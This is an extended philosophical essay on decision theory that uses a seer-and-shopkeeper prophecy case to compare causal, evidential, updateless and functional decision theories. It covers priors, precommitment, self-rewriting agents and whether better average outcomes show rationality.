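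On this approach, the two calculators correspond once their outputs are relabeled, and there is no further question to settle. The US economy is excluded because nobody has found a correspondence with it that an agent could understand and use. The gene is also excluded, because confirming a correspondence would require seeing the gene change with the decision. Armstrong's agent takes both boxes when the predictor reads genes and one box when it runs a simulation, so Armstrong accepts the verdict that Bentham's Bulldog finds absurd.

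How sure would the shopkeeper have to be that the seer really tracks his procedure? Let $p$ be his probability that she does, and make the worst assumption for paying, which is that a seer who does not track it would speak to him regardless. Paying saves 97.9 on average in the first case and wastes 10 in the second, so the policy is worthwhile if

$$97.9\,p > 10\,(1 - p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{10}{107.9} \approx 0.093$$

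A one-in-ten chance that the seer tracks the shopkeeper's reasoning is enough. Under this approach, the right choice depends on how good an agent is at finding correspondences, so two shopkeepers facing the same seer could correctly do different things. Armstrong accepts this weakness. He also admits that a predictor could defeat his agent by rewarding it for choosing its second-best option.

Other defenders would rather define the missing dependence directly. *Operationalizing FDT* includes a proposal to measure how much information the heuristic arguments for two mathematical facts have in common. This measure would apply even when one already knows all the facts involved, so one would not have to pretend not to know them. Its proponent still wants to check whether the results match our intuitions about what depends on what.

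UDT can avoid most of this problem if the case is drawn as a single-player game tree, which shows every chance event and every choice the agent might face. Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's critique, says that UDT is clear wherever such a tree can be drawn, and that FDT was an umbrella term, left vague partly by design. The tree for the prophecy case would state how likely the seer is to speak under each policy. Premise 1 is then true by stipulation, though a real seer might not fit the description, and nobody has to ask what would follow if a function returned something else. But the tree also needs a probability for every chance event, and those probabilities come from the agent's prior.

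### Where the prior comes from

The clearest demonstration of how much the prior matters is a problem due to Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. The agent will never meet Omega again. Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth

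$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and so a UDT agent hands over the $100. CDT and EDT agents, who know that the coin came up tails, keep it.

In the prophecy case, a payer has to pay only when the seer mispredicts him. Omega never mispredicts, yet it still asks half of all payers for money. The case for paying depends entirely on the probability the agent gave to heads before learning the result. If that probability was $h$, paying is the better policy when $10{,}000h > 100(1 - h)$, or when $h$ is above 1/101. Suppose two agents both watched the coin land tails, but one had thought it fair and the other had given heads a probability of 1/200. They now agree completely about the coin, yet under UDT the first should pay and the second should refuse.

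*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes problems by who gains when an agent decides as its past self would have wanted. In some problems, that same agent gains. In counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent who pays no longer believes in, and the claim that paying has a higher expected value "depends entirely on one's prior". The prophecy case resembles counterfactual mugging in this respect, because the shopkeeper who burns the 10 gets nothing for it. The benefit goes to the shopkeeper he would have been if the seer had kept quiet.

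His prior also has to cover what kinds of seer there are. Suppose a share $s$ of them are perverse. They make the same announcement in the same words and it causes the same run, but they make it only to people they expect to pay. If both kinds of seer are right 99% of the time, then a payer hears the prophecy with probability $0.01 + 0.98s$ and a refuser with probability $0.99 - 0.98s$. Paying is the better policy when

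$$110\,(0.01 + 0.98s) < 100\,(0.99 - 0.98s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s < \frac{97.9}{205.8} \approx 0.476$$

| Share of perverse seers | Payer's expected loss | Refuser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 99 |
| 10% | 11.9 | 89.2 |
| 30% | 33.4 | 69.6 |
| 47.6% | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| 50% | 55 | 50 |
| 100% | 108.9 | 1 |

Making the seers more accurate barely changes the limit, which is only 10/21 even when they are infallible. Someone who has no idea which kind he will meet, and so assigns each a probability of 1/2, should refuse.

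Readers of Nesov's post noticed the same thing about Omega. One of them invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse to pay Omega. A later commenter calculated that paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead is below 9/29, or about 31%. That assumes the payment is a tenth of the prize; with Nesov's amounts, the limit is about 33%. Some commenters objected to No-mega because the problem stipulates that the agent has met Omega, but an updateless agent is not supposed to take that into account when it evaluates its policy.

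If the shopkeeper uses the prophecy to revise his opinion of the seer, he would have a reason to wish he had the other policy, whichever one he has. Suppose that 10% of seers are perverse and that he knows his own policy. If he is a payer, hearing the prophecy should make him 92% confident that this seer is perverse, and refusing is the better policy against perverse seers. If he is a refuser, he should be 99.9% confident that she is ordinary, and paying is the better policy against ordinary seers. UDT avoids this circle by evaluating policies with the share of perverse seers kept at 10%, even after he hears the prophecy. A payer therefore burns his 10 while believing that the seer probably picked him because he would.

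He can still learn from experience, like the agent who draws balls from Dai's urn. His policy can be to pay if he has watched seers for years and found few perverse ones, and to refuse if he has found many.

In a discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a sceptic grants that updatelessness is exactly what you need if you only want to maximise expected value by a given prior. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they would be stuck with mistaken priors. For example, a shopkeeper who has no record to go on, and whose prior is that 60% of seers are perverse, will refuse to pay. If every seer in his town is in fact ordinary, he loses 99 on average, just like a CDT agent. UDT achieves the average loss of 1.1 only if the agent's prior is roughly right about the seers he might meet.

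Demski, who defends UDT, considers this a real drawback. A CDT or EDT agent can work out what to do from its present beliefs and preferences, plus some causal information in the case of CDT. A UDT agent also needs a prior, which the description of its present situation does not contain. He thinks one of the main philosophical questions for followers of UDT is what that prior is in real life, including which mathematical truths should already be built into it.

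If Omega uses the parity of a distant digit of pi instead of a coin toss, a UDT agent pays when its prior treats the digit as a toss-up. If its prior already includes the digit, it refuses, because under that prior there was never any chance of the $10,000. *Open problem: thin logical priors* poses the problem of finding a prior that a computer could use, that supports sensible beliefs about counterfactuals, and that includes only a fixed set of logical facts. For the shopkeeper, that set has to include enough arithmetic to get from a 1% chance of losing 110 to an expected loss of 1.1. It must not include what his own decision procedure returns, because one of the two policies would then have a prior probability of zero and he could not compare them. But what his procedure returns follows from the same arithmetic, so his prior has to leave out some of its own consequences, and nobody yet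 knows how to specify which.

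## Precommitment, and what causal decision theory already accepts

The difficulties about logic and priors do not affect premise 2 of the average-outcome argument, that agents who follow CDT are refusers. But that premise holds only if nothing has already bound the agent to pay. Precommitment, or binding, is an act that causally fixes a later choice, and a CDT agent who learns about the seer early enough will want to bind himself.

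Suppose the shopkeeper can sign an irrevocable order for his banker to burn 10 units of his money if the seer ever makes the prophecy to him. The order counts as paying, and the seer predicts people who have signed one as accurately as she predicts everyone else. She makes her prediction on Monday night and, if she speaks at all, does so on Wednesday morning.

If he signs on Monday afternoon, the seer will find that he would pay when she considers him that night, and he expects to lose 1.1. If he doesn't sign, he will refuse to pay when the time comes, so he expects to lose 99. A CDT agent therefore signs, and would give the banker up to 97.9 for the service.

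On Tuesday the prediction exists but nobody has heard it. Let $p$ be the shopkeeper's probability that the seer predicted refusal. He expects to lose $100p$ if he leaves the order unsigned and $110p$ if he signs. As a CDT agent, he uses the same $p$ in both cases, because signing now can't change what she predicted last night. Signing costs him $10p$ on average, so he declines even if the banker charges nothing. Since he knows how he reasons, he will put $p$ at about 0.99, and he would pay up to 9.9 to stop a relative from signing for him.

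On Wednesday, after the prophecy, the 100 is gone and paying would only add 10 to the loss.

| | Monday, before she predicts | Tuesday, before she speaks | Wednesday, after she speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent's expected loss if bound to pay | 1.1 | 108.9 | 110 |
| CDT agent's expected loss if not bound | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| What CDT recommends | Bind, for any fee up to 97.9 | Decline, even if free | Refuse to pay |
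| What UDT recommends | A policy of paying | A policy of paying | Pay |

A UDT agent evaluates the two policies by the same prior on all three days, so he wants the payment made on each of them. He gains nothing from the banker's order, because he would burn the 10 without it.

Strictly, a CDT agent's deadline for precommitting is the moment when the seer collects her information, which may come before she makes her prediction. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, divides the problem at that point. Burgess argues that an agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box before then, and should commit to taking only that box. Afterwards, Burgess recommends taking both.

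Both theories therefore accept that a real precommitment reduces expected disutility from 99 to 1.1. A causal decision theorist can accept the calculation and urge everyone in town to visit the banker on Monday. The dispute is about people who never bound themselves, perhaps because they first heard of the seer when she was already speaking. Premise 2 is true of these people, but not of every CDT agent. The dispute remains even if we treat UDT as a theory of which commitments to make.

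### Blaming the missing banker

A defender of CDT can say that the unbound shopkeeper loses 99 on average because he had no way to bind himself, not because he reasoned badly. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend CDT this way with a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end within an hour. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden, and she values staying there more than any amount of apple. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece gets her more apple and doesn't affect whether she takes infinitely many. If she reasons like this every time, she takes them all and loses the Garden.

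If Eve can bind herself to take the first million pieces and no more, she can eat them and stay in the Garden. A plan she can revise does not help, because after the millionth piece she has just as good a reason to take the next. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an Eve who cannot bind herself, and who is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, is rationally required to take every piece. They hold that each of her choices is rational, and they accept no further standard by which the whole sequence could be irrational. They attribute her expulsion to her inability to bind herself.

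Eve's binding has to be almost perfectly reliable. If each later piece carried even a tiny independent chance that she would take it anyway, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many. The shopkeeper's binding can be less reliable. If his banker carries out the order nine times in ten, and the seer takes that into account, his expected loss is $(0.99 - 0.9 \times 0.98) \times 109$, or about 11.8. A CDT agent would still pay up to 87.2 on Monday for that binding.

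Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the assumption behind this defence the Binding Principle. It holds that a decision theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects the principle because giving an agent the power to bind itself adds options, which changes the decision problem. The shopkeeper would have been fine with a banker, but that is a different situation from the one he is in. Meacham points out that omniscience would be useful too, but that doesn't justify ignoring what a theory recommends for people who lack it.

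He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. But this does not rescue CDT, because he can write down a theory that does avoid it. His "committal decision theory" ranks comprehensive strategies, which are rules giving an act for every decision problem the agent might face. It ranks them by

$$CoEU(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\; iu(w_i)$$

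where $ic$ and $iu$ are the probabilities and utilities the agent started out with, and $w_i$ is a way the world might be. The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for the problem it is in. In effect, it does what it would once have bound itself to do, although it never had to bind itself or even foresee the problem.

This is a close relative of UDT, and it comes in two versions. The shopkeeper pays on the evidential version, but on the causal version he pays only if the seer formed her prediction after the time at which his starting probabilities apply, since a strategy can't cause anything before then. Meacham admits that such rules also have odd results. Under them, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar should go there even if she is fairly sure she would drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

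Meacham also shows that the Binding Principle would not protect CDT from the charge that it makes its followers poorer. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem acts before the agent is born. A CDT agent with a perfect power to bind itself never has a reason to use it, and leaves with $1,000. Similarly, if the seer made her prediction before the shopkeeper's birth, every day of his life until she speaks is like Tuesday, and he would never sign even if he always had access to the banker. An EDT agent would sign, because signing is good evidence that the seer predicted payment. So premise 2 holds even for some CDT agents who could have bound themselves at any time, and the lack of a banker can't fully explain CDT agents' losses.

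### Binding oneself just in case

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, agrees that anyone who can commit to one box before the prediction should do so. But he thinks that binding turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. So a rational agent can end up taking one box without ever rationally deciding to. On this view, a shopkeeper who signed on Monday is a payer, but his payment on Wednesday is no evidence that paying is a rational choice.

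Schwarz reads Arntzenius and colleagues as concluding that ideally rational agents need the ability to bind themselves, and he is somewhat sympathetic to the idea. Their paper claims only that this ability is useful and that lacking it is no "deficiency in rationality". On Schwarz's stronger reading, the shopkeeper without a banker falls short of an ideal because he lacks this ability, not because he lacks a better decision theory.

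Schwarz thinks that whether people should bind themselves in advance, in case they ever meet a predictor, depends on which predictors there are. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has worked out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb problem, and has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes here, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. Schwarz considers the demon no more far-fetched than Newcomb's predictor.

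The equivalent for the shopkeeper is a silent seer who starts a run on the shop of anyone who would pay the talkative seer. If both seers are 99% accurate and he will meet exactly one of them, committing in advance to pay is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting the silent one is below about one half.

One of Schwarz's readers objected that revengeful demons are rare, whereas people face something like Newcomb's problem whenever others judge their character before deciding whether to trust them. Schwarz wondered how much this objection relies on a simple view of what people want. Many people care about their integrity and reputation, which gives them ordinary reasons to keep their word. The shopkeeper does not have these reasons, since nobody will ever learn of the payment.

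### Deciding early

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012), who had been a two-boxer for decades, tries to justify one-boxing within CDT by separating a decision from the act that carries it out. His argument is easiest to follow in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of misery but no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the person gets the money whether or not they later drink. By noon the person will have no reason to drink, and anyone who sees this in advance seems unable to form the intention.

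Spohn's answer is that a decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. A CDT agent who compares the effects of possible decisions prefers deciding to drink, because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of misery. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so the agent drinks at noon without further thought. He likewise treats the decision in Newcomb's problem as a common cause of the prediction and the act of taking one box. Every causal arrow in his diagrams runs forward in time. He would still tell people to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, where a gene causes the cancer and the decision to smoke does not.

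One objection is that many people in Newcomb's problem learn about it only when they are standing in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that they may have been committed to taking one box all along and discover this by deliberating, much as someone can believe for years that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

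It looks weaker still in the prophecy case, where the shopkeeper has evidence about what he will discover. If he began by thinking himself equally likely to be a payer or a refuser, hearing the prophecy should make him 99% sure that he is a refuser. If he finds that he was committed after all, he will pay, as a man who had signed the banker's order would. If he finds no commitment, it is too late to form one that the seer could have noticed, and nothing in Spohn's model gives him a reason to burn the 10. On Spohn's argument, therefore, CDT agents whose settled character commits them to paying, as the banker's order would, also count as payers, but the rest are still refusers.

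### Rewriting the agent

An agent binds itself most thoroughly by replacing its whole way of deciding. Soares and Fallenstein consider a CDT agent that can rewrite its own program and is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before it is copied, the agent can cause both players to cooperate by rewriting itself, so CDT recommends the rewrite. Once the copy exists, CDT recommends leaving the program alone, because rewriting one player would not change the other.

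A CDT agent would not turn itself into a UDT agent, either. It would rewrite itself to follow whatever policy had the best causal consequences as judged at the moment of rewriting. In Newcomb's problem, according to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the resulting successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself. It takes both if she examined the original CDT agent and worked out from it what the successor would do. Any further agents that the successor builds will also treat the moment of the original rewriting as special.

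Suppose the shopkeeper rewrites himself at noon on Monday. From then on he pays seers who study him after noon and refuses those who finished studying him that morning, even if they foresaw the rewriting perfectly. At noon he can see that being willing to pay the morning's seers would cost him 10 whenever one of them speaks and could not cause any of them to keep quiet. He is applying CDT correctly, though he would be wrong by UDT's standard.

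Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail is a second case where CDT recommends paying to be bound. A researcher releases a costly virus only against an agent he expects to pay him $100 million. If the agent binds itself to refuse before he obtains its source code, he does not release the virus, so a CDT agent would pay up to $100 million to bind itself.

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a version called Retro Blackmail, in which the researcher already has the agent's original code when the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself. He has not yet decided whether to release the virus, and he will consider what an agent with that code would do with the chance. A CDT agent treats his reasoning about the old code as beyond its influence. It expects him to release the virus, and it would rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million. They calculate that it might spend $49 million to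 avoid being made into an agent that refuses. The shopkeeper who would pay 9.9 on Tuesday to keep the order unsigned makes the same calculation.

### Whether CDT condemns itself

Critics can use these results to argue that CDT fails by its own standard, because its followers would pay to stop following it. Meacham makes this argument precise with an idea from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A theory is self-recommending if the strategies its followers carry out are among those the theory ranks highest. On Monday, CDT ranks a strategy of paying above the one that an unbound CDT agent will carry out, by a margin of 97.9. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget what they know, to change what they want or to break the rule they follow, since any theory might advise them to bind themselves in advance. None of these exceptions applies to the shopkeeper. EDT fails the same test in the transparent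 version of Newcomb's problem.

The usual reply is that any theory can imply that people should abandon it if the rewards are right. Parfit (1984) imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", and concludes that a theory of rationality can imply that people should make themselves irrational by its own standard without being false.

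In a later essay, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) credits Shelly Kagan with an objection to using one theory's advice as support for another. Applied here, the objection is that if CDT is true, burning the 10 on Wednesday is irrational whatever CDT recommended on Monday, and if CDT is false, its recommendation on Monday is no reason to believe UDT. Either way, the value of binding oneself to pay does not show that an unbound person should pay.

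In that essay, Parfit argues against the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that the agent benefits from having. Parfit imagines being on a desert island with a man who keeps threatening to set off a bomb. Since neither can deceive the other, Parfit benefits from becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Ignoring that threat would be fatal, and Parfit thinks it would plainly be irrational.

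Gauthier came to agree that people need not stick to a disposition once they know that it has failed them. In the prophecy case, this concession removes the benefit of being disposed to pay. A payer who hears the prophecy knows that his disposition has failed to protect him, so if he will never meet another seer, he is free to keep the 10. But the seer considers only what he would do on hearing the prophecy, so she will treat him as a refuser if he would keep the money at that point.

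Parfit's reply defeats the charge in its simplest form, because UDT is open to the same kind of bribe. If a rich eccentric offered 1,000 to anyone who let a hypnotist remove their belief in UDT, a UDT agent with little else at stake should accept. But the eccentric pays people for what they believe, whereas the seer responds only to whether the shopkeeper would pay. Meacham's test compares strategies by the acts they prescribe, so UDT does not fail it merely because someone dislikes UDT. CDT, however, does fail it in the prophecy case. Meacham counts failure as a flaw that a theory's merits might outweigh.

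## Whether better average outcomes show greater rationality

CDT fails Meacham's test because of what it recommends on Monday. This doesn't settle whether a refuser who first learns of the seer on Wednesday, when she speaks to him, does anything wrong by keeping his 10. The average-outcome argument implies that he does, because refusers lose 99 on average and payers lose 1.1. To infer irrationality from these averages, the argument needs premise 3, that the comparison is fair, and premise 4, that a theory whose followers predictably do worse in a fair problem is irrational. Causal decision theorists have resisted this inference for almost fifty years.

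### From Gibbard and Harper to Yudkowsky and Soares

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave CDT one of its early formulations, answered the argument in 1978. They accepted that people who take only one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer, but concluded that someone who predicts behaviour well can make irrationality profitable by rewarding it. Lewis (1981) agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the riches were "reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" taking one box, since doing so doesn't cause the money to appear.

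Lewis then asked whether one-boxers should at least accept Gibbard and Harper's moral, and concluded with regret that they need not. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave the million for whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. If EDT counts taking both boxes as irrational, then taking both is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it. The same problem arises if EDT counts one-boxing as irrational. No predictor could keep this promise, so a follower of EDT can never be sure, while choosing, that the irrational choice will make people rich and the rational one won't. A follower of CDT is sure of this in Newcomb's problem. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which two-boxers can consistently hold that their poverty doesn't show they chose irrationally, and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

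James Joyce endorsed the causalist reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). This reply was easier to accept while the main theory that recommended one-boxing was EDT, which also seems to recommend giving up harmless smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the reply loses this support once a theory recommends both one-boxing and smoking. Without independent evidence that the theory is flawed, they argue, anyone who gives this reply is just assuming that one-boxing is irrational. They propose instead to compare theories by the utility their followers obtain, and report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

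### What the refuser had to choose from

Causalists can reply, without calling anyone irrational, that we should judge people by what they do with the options they have, and that payers and refusers mostly have different options. In the earlier calculation, 99,000 of the 100,000 refusers had to choose between losing 100 and losing 110, but only 1,000 of the payers did. All the refusers who faced that choice took the better option and lost 100, while all the payers who faced it lost 110.

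Payers do better only because of the seer's silence, and paying when she speaks slightly reduces their advantage. In *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer Chloe makes the same complaint to her richer rival Erica: "you had more money in front of you!"

Wells (2019) develops this reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer who is very good at judging eye colour puts a million dollars in the opaque box for blue-eyed people and nothing for anyone else. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes only the opaque box, while green-eyed Green always takes both. Blue gets rich although he leaves $1,000 behind every month, and Green stays poor although he could not have done better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. Suppose the predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. One-boxers then get rich because they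 have the property, and their wealth is no evidence that they choose well.

Eye colour, however, stays the same whatever policy a person adopts, as left-handedness does among the shopkeepers. If premise 1 is true, the shopkeeper's policy does affect their opportunities, because it is why the seer keeps quiet about payers. Bluecomb is therefore a good reply to an argument from the averages alone, but not to one that has already established premise 1. A causal decision theorist can still correctly point out that by Wednesday the policy can no longer influence the seer, and the choice can affect only the 10. But this counts against paying only if the rationality of a choice depends solely on what the choice can still affect, which defenders of UDT deny.

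The reply also needs an account of what counts as having an opportunity. Ahmed (2019) supports this point with Frankfurt cases. In a typical case, someone acts for his own reasons, unaware that a bystander would have made him do the same thing if he had been about to do anything else. Many philosophers hold him responsible for the act even though he could not have done otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who defends CDT by appealing to opportunities must say that certain opportunities are available in these cases.

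Wells accepts that wealth is evidence of rationality when opportunities are equal, and he constructs a game in which EDT loses by that standard. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, which brings no added benefit. After the coin toss, a predictor (here a perfect one) foresees which option the player will choose and sets a light. She turns it on if the box holds the cheque and the player will take the box for free, and off if the box holds the invoice and the player will buy the box. In the other two cases, she tosses another coin to set the light. The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

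If the light is on, buying the box is conclusive evidence that it holds the cheque, so buying gains $3,000. Taking it for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice and gains about $2,667 on average. If the light is off, buying loses about $3,667 on average, while taking it for free loses $4,000 for certain. An EDT agent who looked would therefore buy in either case. Foreseeing this, she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 a game on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 a game on average.

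*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* defends EDT by denying that Wells has described a problem in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents with the same opportunities. It distinguishes four problems that his example could describe, and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. Even if Wells is right about EDT, his example doesn't count against UDT. The coin toss fixes the contents of the box independently of anyone's policy, so a UDT agent takes the box for free whatever the light shows and does as well as the CDT agent.

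### Rewards for acts and rewards for theories

Both sides agree that doing well does not always show good reasoning. The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed a minimum, and a prize for honestly believing the conclusion of a fallacious argument. Premise 3 has to exclude such cases. Yudkowsky and Soares try to exclude them by requiring that the outcome depend on the agent's behaviour and not on the theory behind it.

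Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, calls a problem "theory-extensional" if its conditions for reward and punishment don't essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. Punishing people for following CDT is no evidence against it, just as poisoning every patient who receives a flu treatment would not show that the treatment is useless.

The prophecy case passes this test, because the seer considers only whether the hearer would pay. For the same reason, Greene holds that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for predicted one-boxing, not for irrationality. Greene thinks anyone who considers one-boxing irrational should accept that rational agents end up poorer.

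Bentham's Bulldog thinks rewarding predicted behaviour is unfair too. He imagines a predictor who gives a million dollars to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and nothing to people who would take one. Defenders of FDT may object that this reward depends on their decision theory, but he replies that Newcomb's problem also makes the contents of a box depend on the agent's judgement about a decision problem.

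Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer, because their test excludes rewards for what someone would do in a different problem. But they then need to say where one problem ends and another begins, which is difficult in the prophecy case. A payer who never hears from the seer has no decision to make, and he keeps his 100 because of what he would do in a situation that never arises for him. According to UDT, silence and prophecy are two branches of a single problem that begins before the seer makes up her mind. Payers do better by 97.9 in that problem. If the problem instead begins when the shopkeeper hears the prophecy, it is still fair, since everyone in it has the same two options, but refusers do better by 10. Premise 3 is therefore true on either description, but which theory it favors depends on the description chosen.

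The test also passes some problems that seem unfair. Suppose another seer owns an exact copy of a certain UDT shopkeeper, and makes the prophecy only to people she expects to respond as the copy would. Her rule depends only on how people respond. But the copy always decides as the shopkeeper does, so he nearly always hears the prophecy. His best option is to refuse, and he still loses 99 on average, while a neighbour who would pay out of superstition expects to lose only 1.1.

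Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar game, which punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of an FDT agent. They call it intuitively unfair and suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who must choose differently from a copy of itself, but they admit they do not know how to make such corrections in general. The UDT shopkeeper is now close to the position that Lewis thought EDT's followers could never be in, because he can see beforehand that people with the other policy will do better. He can also defend himself much as a causal decision theorist would, by saying that he made the best of what he had and that his neighbour had better opportunities.

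### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene offers the fullest defence of premise 4, by treating decision theory as an experimental science. Just as pharmacologists run trials to find out how well a drug works, decision theorists can test acts or theories with thought experiments. In these experiments, they stipulate that the agent's beliefs match the real chances. Greene notes that this is necessary even in Newcomb's problem, since Nozick originally specified only that the agent has great confidence in the predictor, which doesn't imply anything about who actually ends up rich. Similarly, payers lose 1.1 on average only if the seer really misjudges 1% of them.

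The experimenter must also decide whether to vary people's acts or their decision theories. Greene uses Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, in which a psychologist offers someone a thousand-dollar bill, having already put a million dollars in their bank account if he predicted that they would refuse it. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it does not cause, everyone who accepts is $1,000 richer than if they had refused. If we vary the person's decision theory, starting before the prediction, people whose theory tells them to refuse usually end up with the million. Similarly, varying the act favours keeping the 10, while varying the theory favours one that recommends burning it. Greene concludes that one-boxers can agree with causal decision theorists that causes are what matter, but disagree about whether to study the effects of acts or of theories.

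Greene studies theories on the grounds that rationality should help people achieve their aims. Bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can all get in the way, but it would be odd if rationality did too. Once we remove differences in luck, beliefs and abilities, the people who tend to do best should be the most rational. A causal decision theorist would also want to remove differences in circumstances, and among people who have all lost the 100, refusers do best. Greene can let circumstances vary only because the theory a person follows affects them.

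In Greene's causal version, a trial begins when the agent can first adopt a theory. If the seer made her prediction before the shopkeeper was born, no theory he adopts can affect it. Greene thinks an experiment that let her prediction vary would test whatever produced the shopkeeper, not his decision-making. So Greene's argument gives him no reason to pay that seer, although UDT still tells him to. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem. Meacham, whom Greene quotes, says that if a theory's followers generally end up richer, that is a prima facie reason to favour it, which is a weaker conclusion than premise 4 draws. The prophecy case gives UDT such a reason, but other considerations could outweigh it.

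In June 2026, Sjölander formalized this kind of trial in a causal model where following a theory is itself a cause of how well people do. He scores a theory by how a population would fare if a policy-maker got everyone to follow it. For Newcomb's problem, he adds the assumption that if two theories always lead to the same act, the predictor is equally likely to expect two-boxing under both. This assumption is close to a mathematical version of the fairness test.

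Whether EDT or CDT scores higher then depends on what the predictor looks at. If she reads eye movements, body language or neural activity, she might notice that someone has switched decision theories, and EDT can score higher. If she uses only traits such as age and education, which don't change when someone switches theories, CDT scores higher.

Sjölander also proposes a "personal decision theory", under which each agent maximises utility using a model of what would happen to that agent, whereas CDT, as he defines it, uses the average effect across a population. He proves that no theory scores higher than the personal one, under the same assumptions as his result about CDT. Those assumptions fail when a seer responds to people's policies, so refusers can't appeal to this theorem. In Newcomb's problem, personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes and scores the same as CDT.

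Bentham's Bulldog doubts that any comparison of decision theories by their outcomes can be neutral. He says that FDT may get people the most utility that depends on their decision algorithm, but CDT gets them the most utility causally and EDT the most evidentially, so each theory wins by its own measure. Wells similarly warns one-boxers against assuming that a rational choice maximises expected return, because EDT tells people to maximise exactly that. Premise 4 has the same weakness when used to support UDT, because it relies on the average taken before the seer decides, which is the quantity UDT uses to rank policies.

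Sjölander's score partly answers this objection, since it applies to every theory in the same way and doesn't always favour the same one. It also undermines one of the objection's examples, the smoking lesion problem, where Bentham's Bulldog says that EDT agents do best on average because people who abstain are healthier. If a policy-maker taught everyone EDT, people with the lesion would also give up smoking, but they would get cancer as often as before.

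His other examples are harder to dismiss. He says that academic philosophers would think him silly if he adopted FDT, which would make him sad. A score that measured every effect of holding a theory would include that sadness. To exclude it, we would again need the fairness test, which depends on the unsettled question of where a problem begins. The score also ranks theories by the effects of holding them, so a causal decision theorist can accept all the figures as a guide to which theory to teach.

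### Whose losses to average

Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population than purely selfish CDT agents, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He would rather compare how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how they came to face them. He says selfish CDT agents generally do better by that standard, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one. In the prophecy case, his test compares people who have heard the prophecy, regardless of why the seer chose them.

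We can run both tests as randomised trials. In one, we toss a coin to make each shopkeeper a payer or a refuser before the seer studies anyone. In the other, we toss the coin after she has made her prophecy, and only for shopkeepers who have heard it.

| When the coin assigns the policy | Payers' average loss | Refusers' average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the seer studies anyone | 1.1 | 99 |
| After she speaks, among those who heard her | 110 | 100 |

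Neither trial is biased, since chance alone determines who pays. They measure the effects of adopting the same policy at different times.

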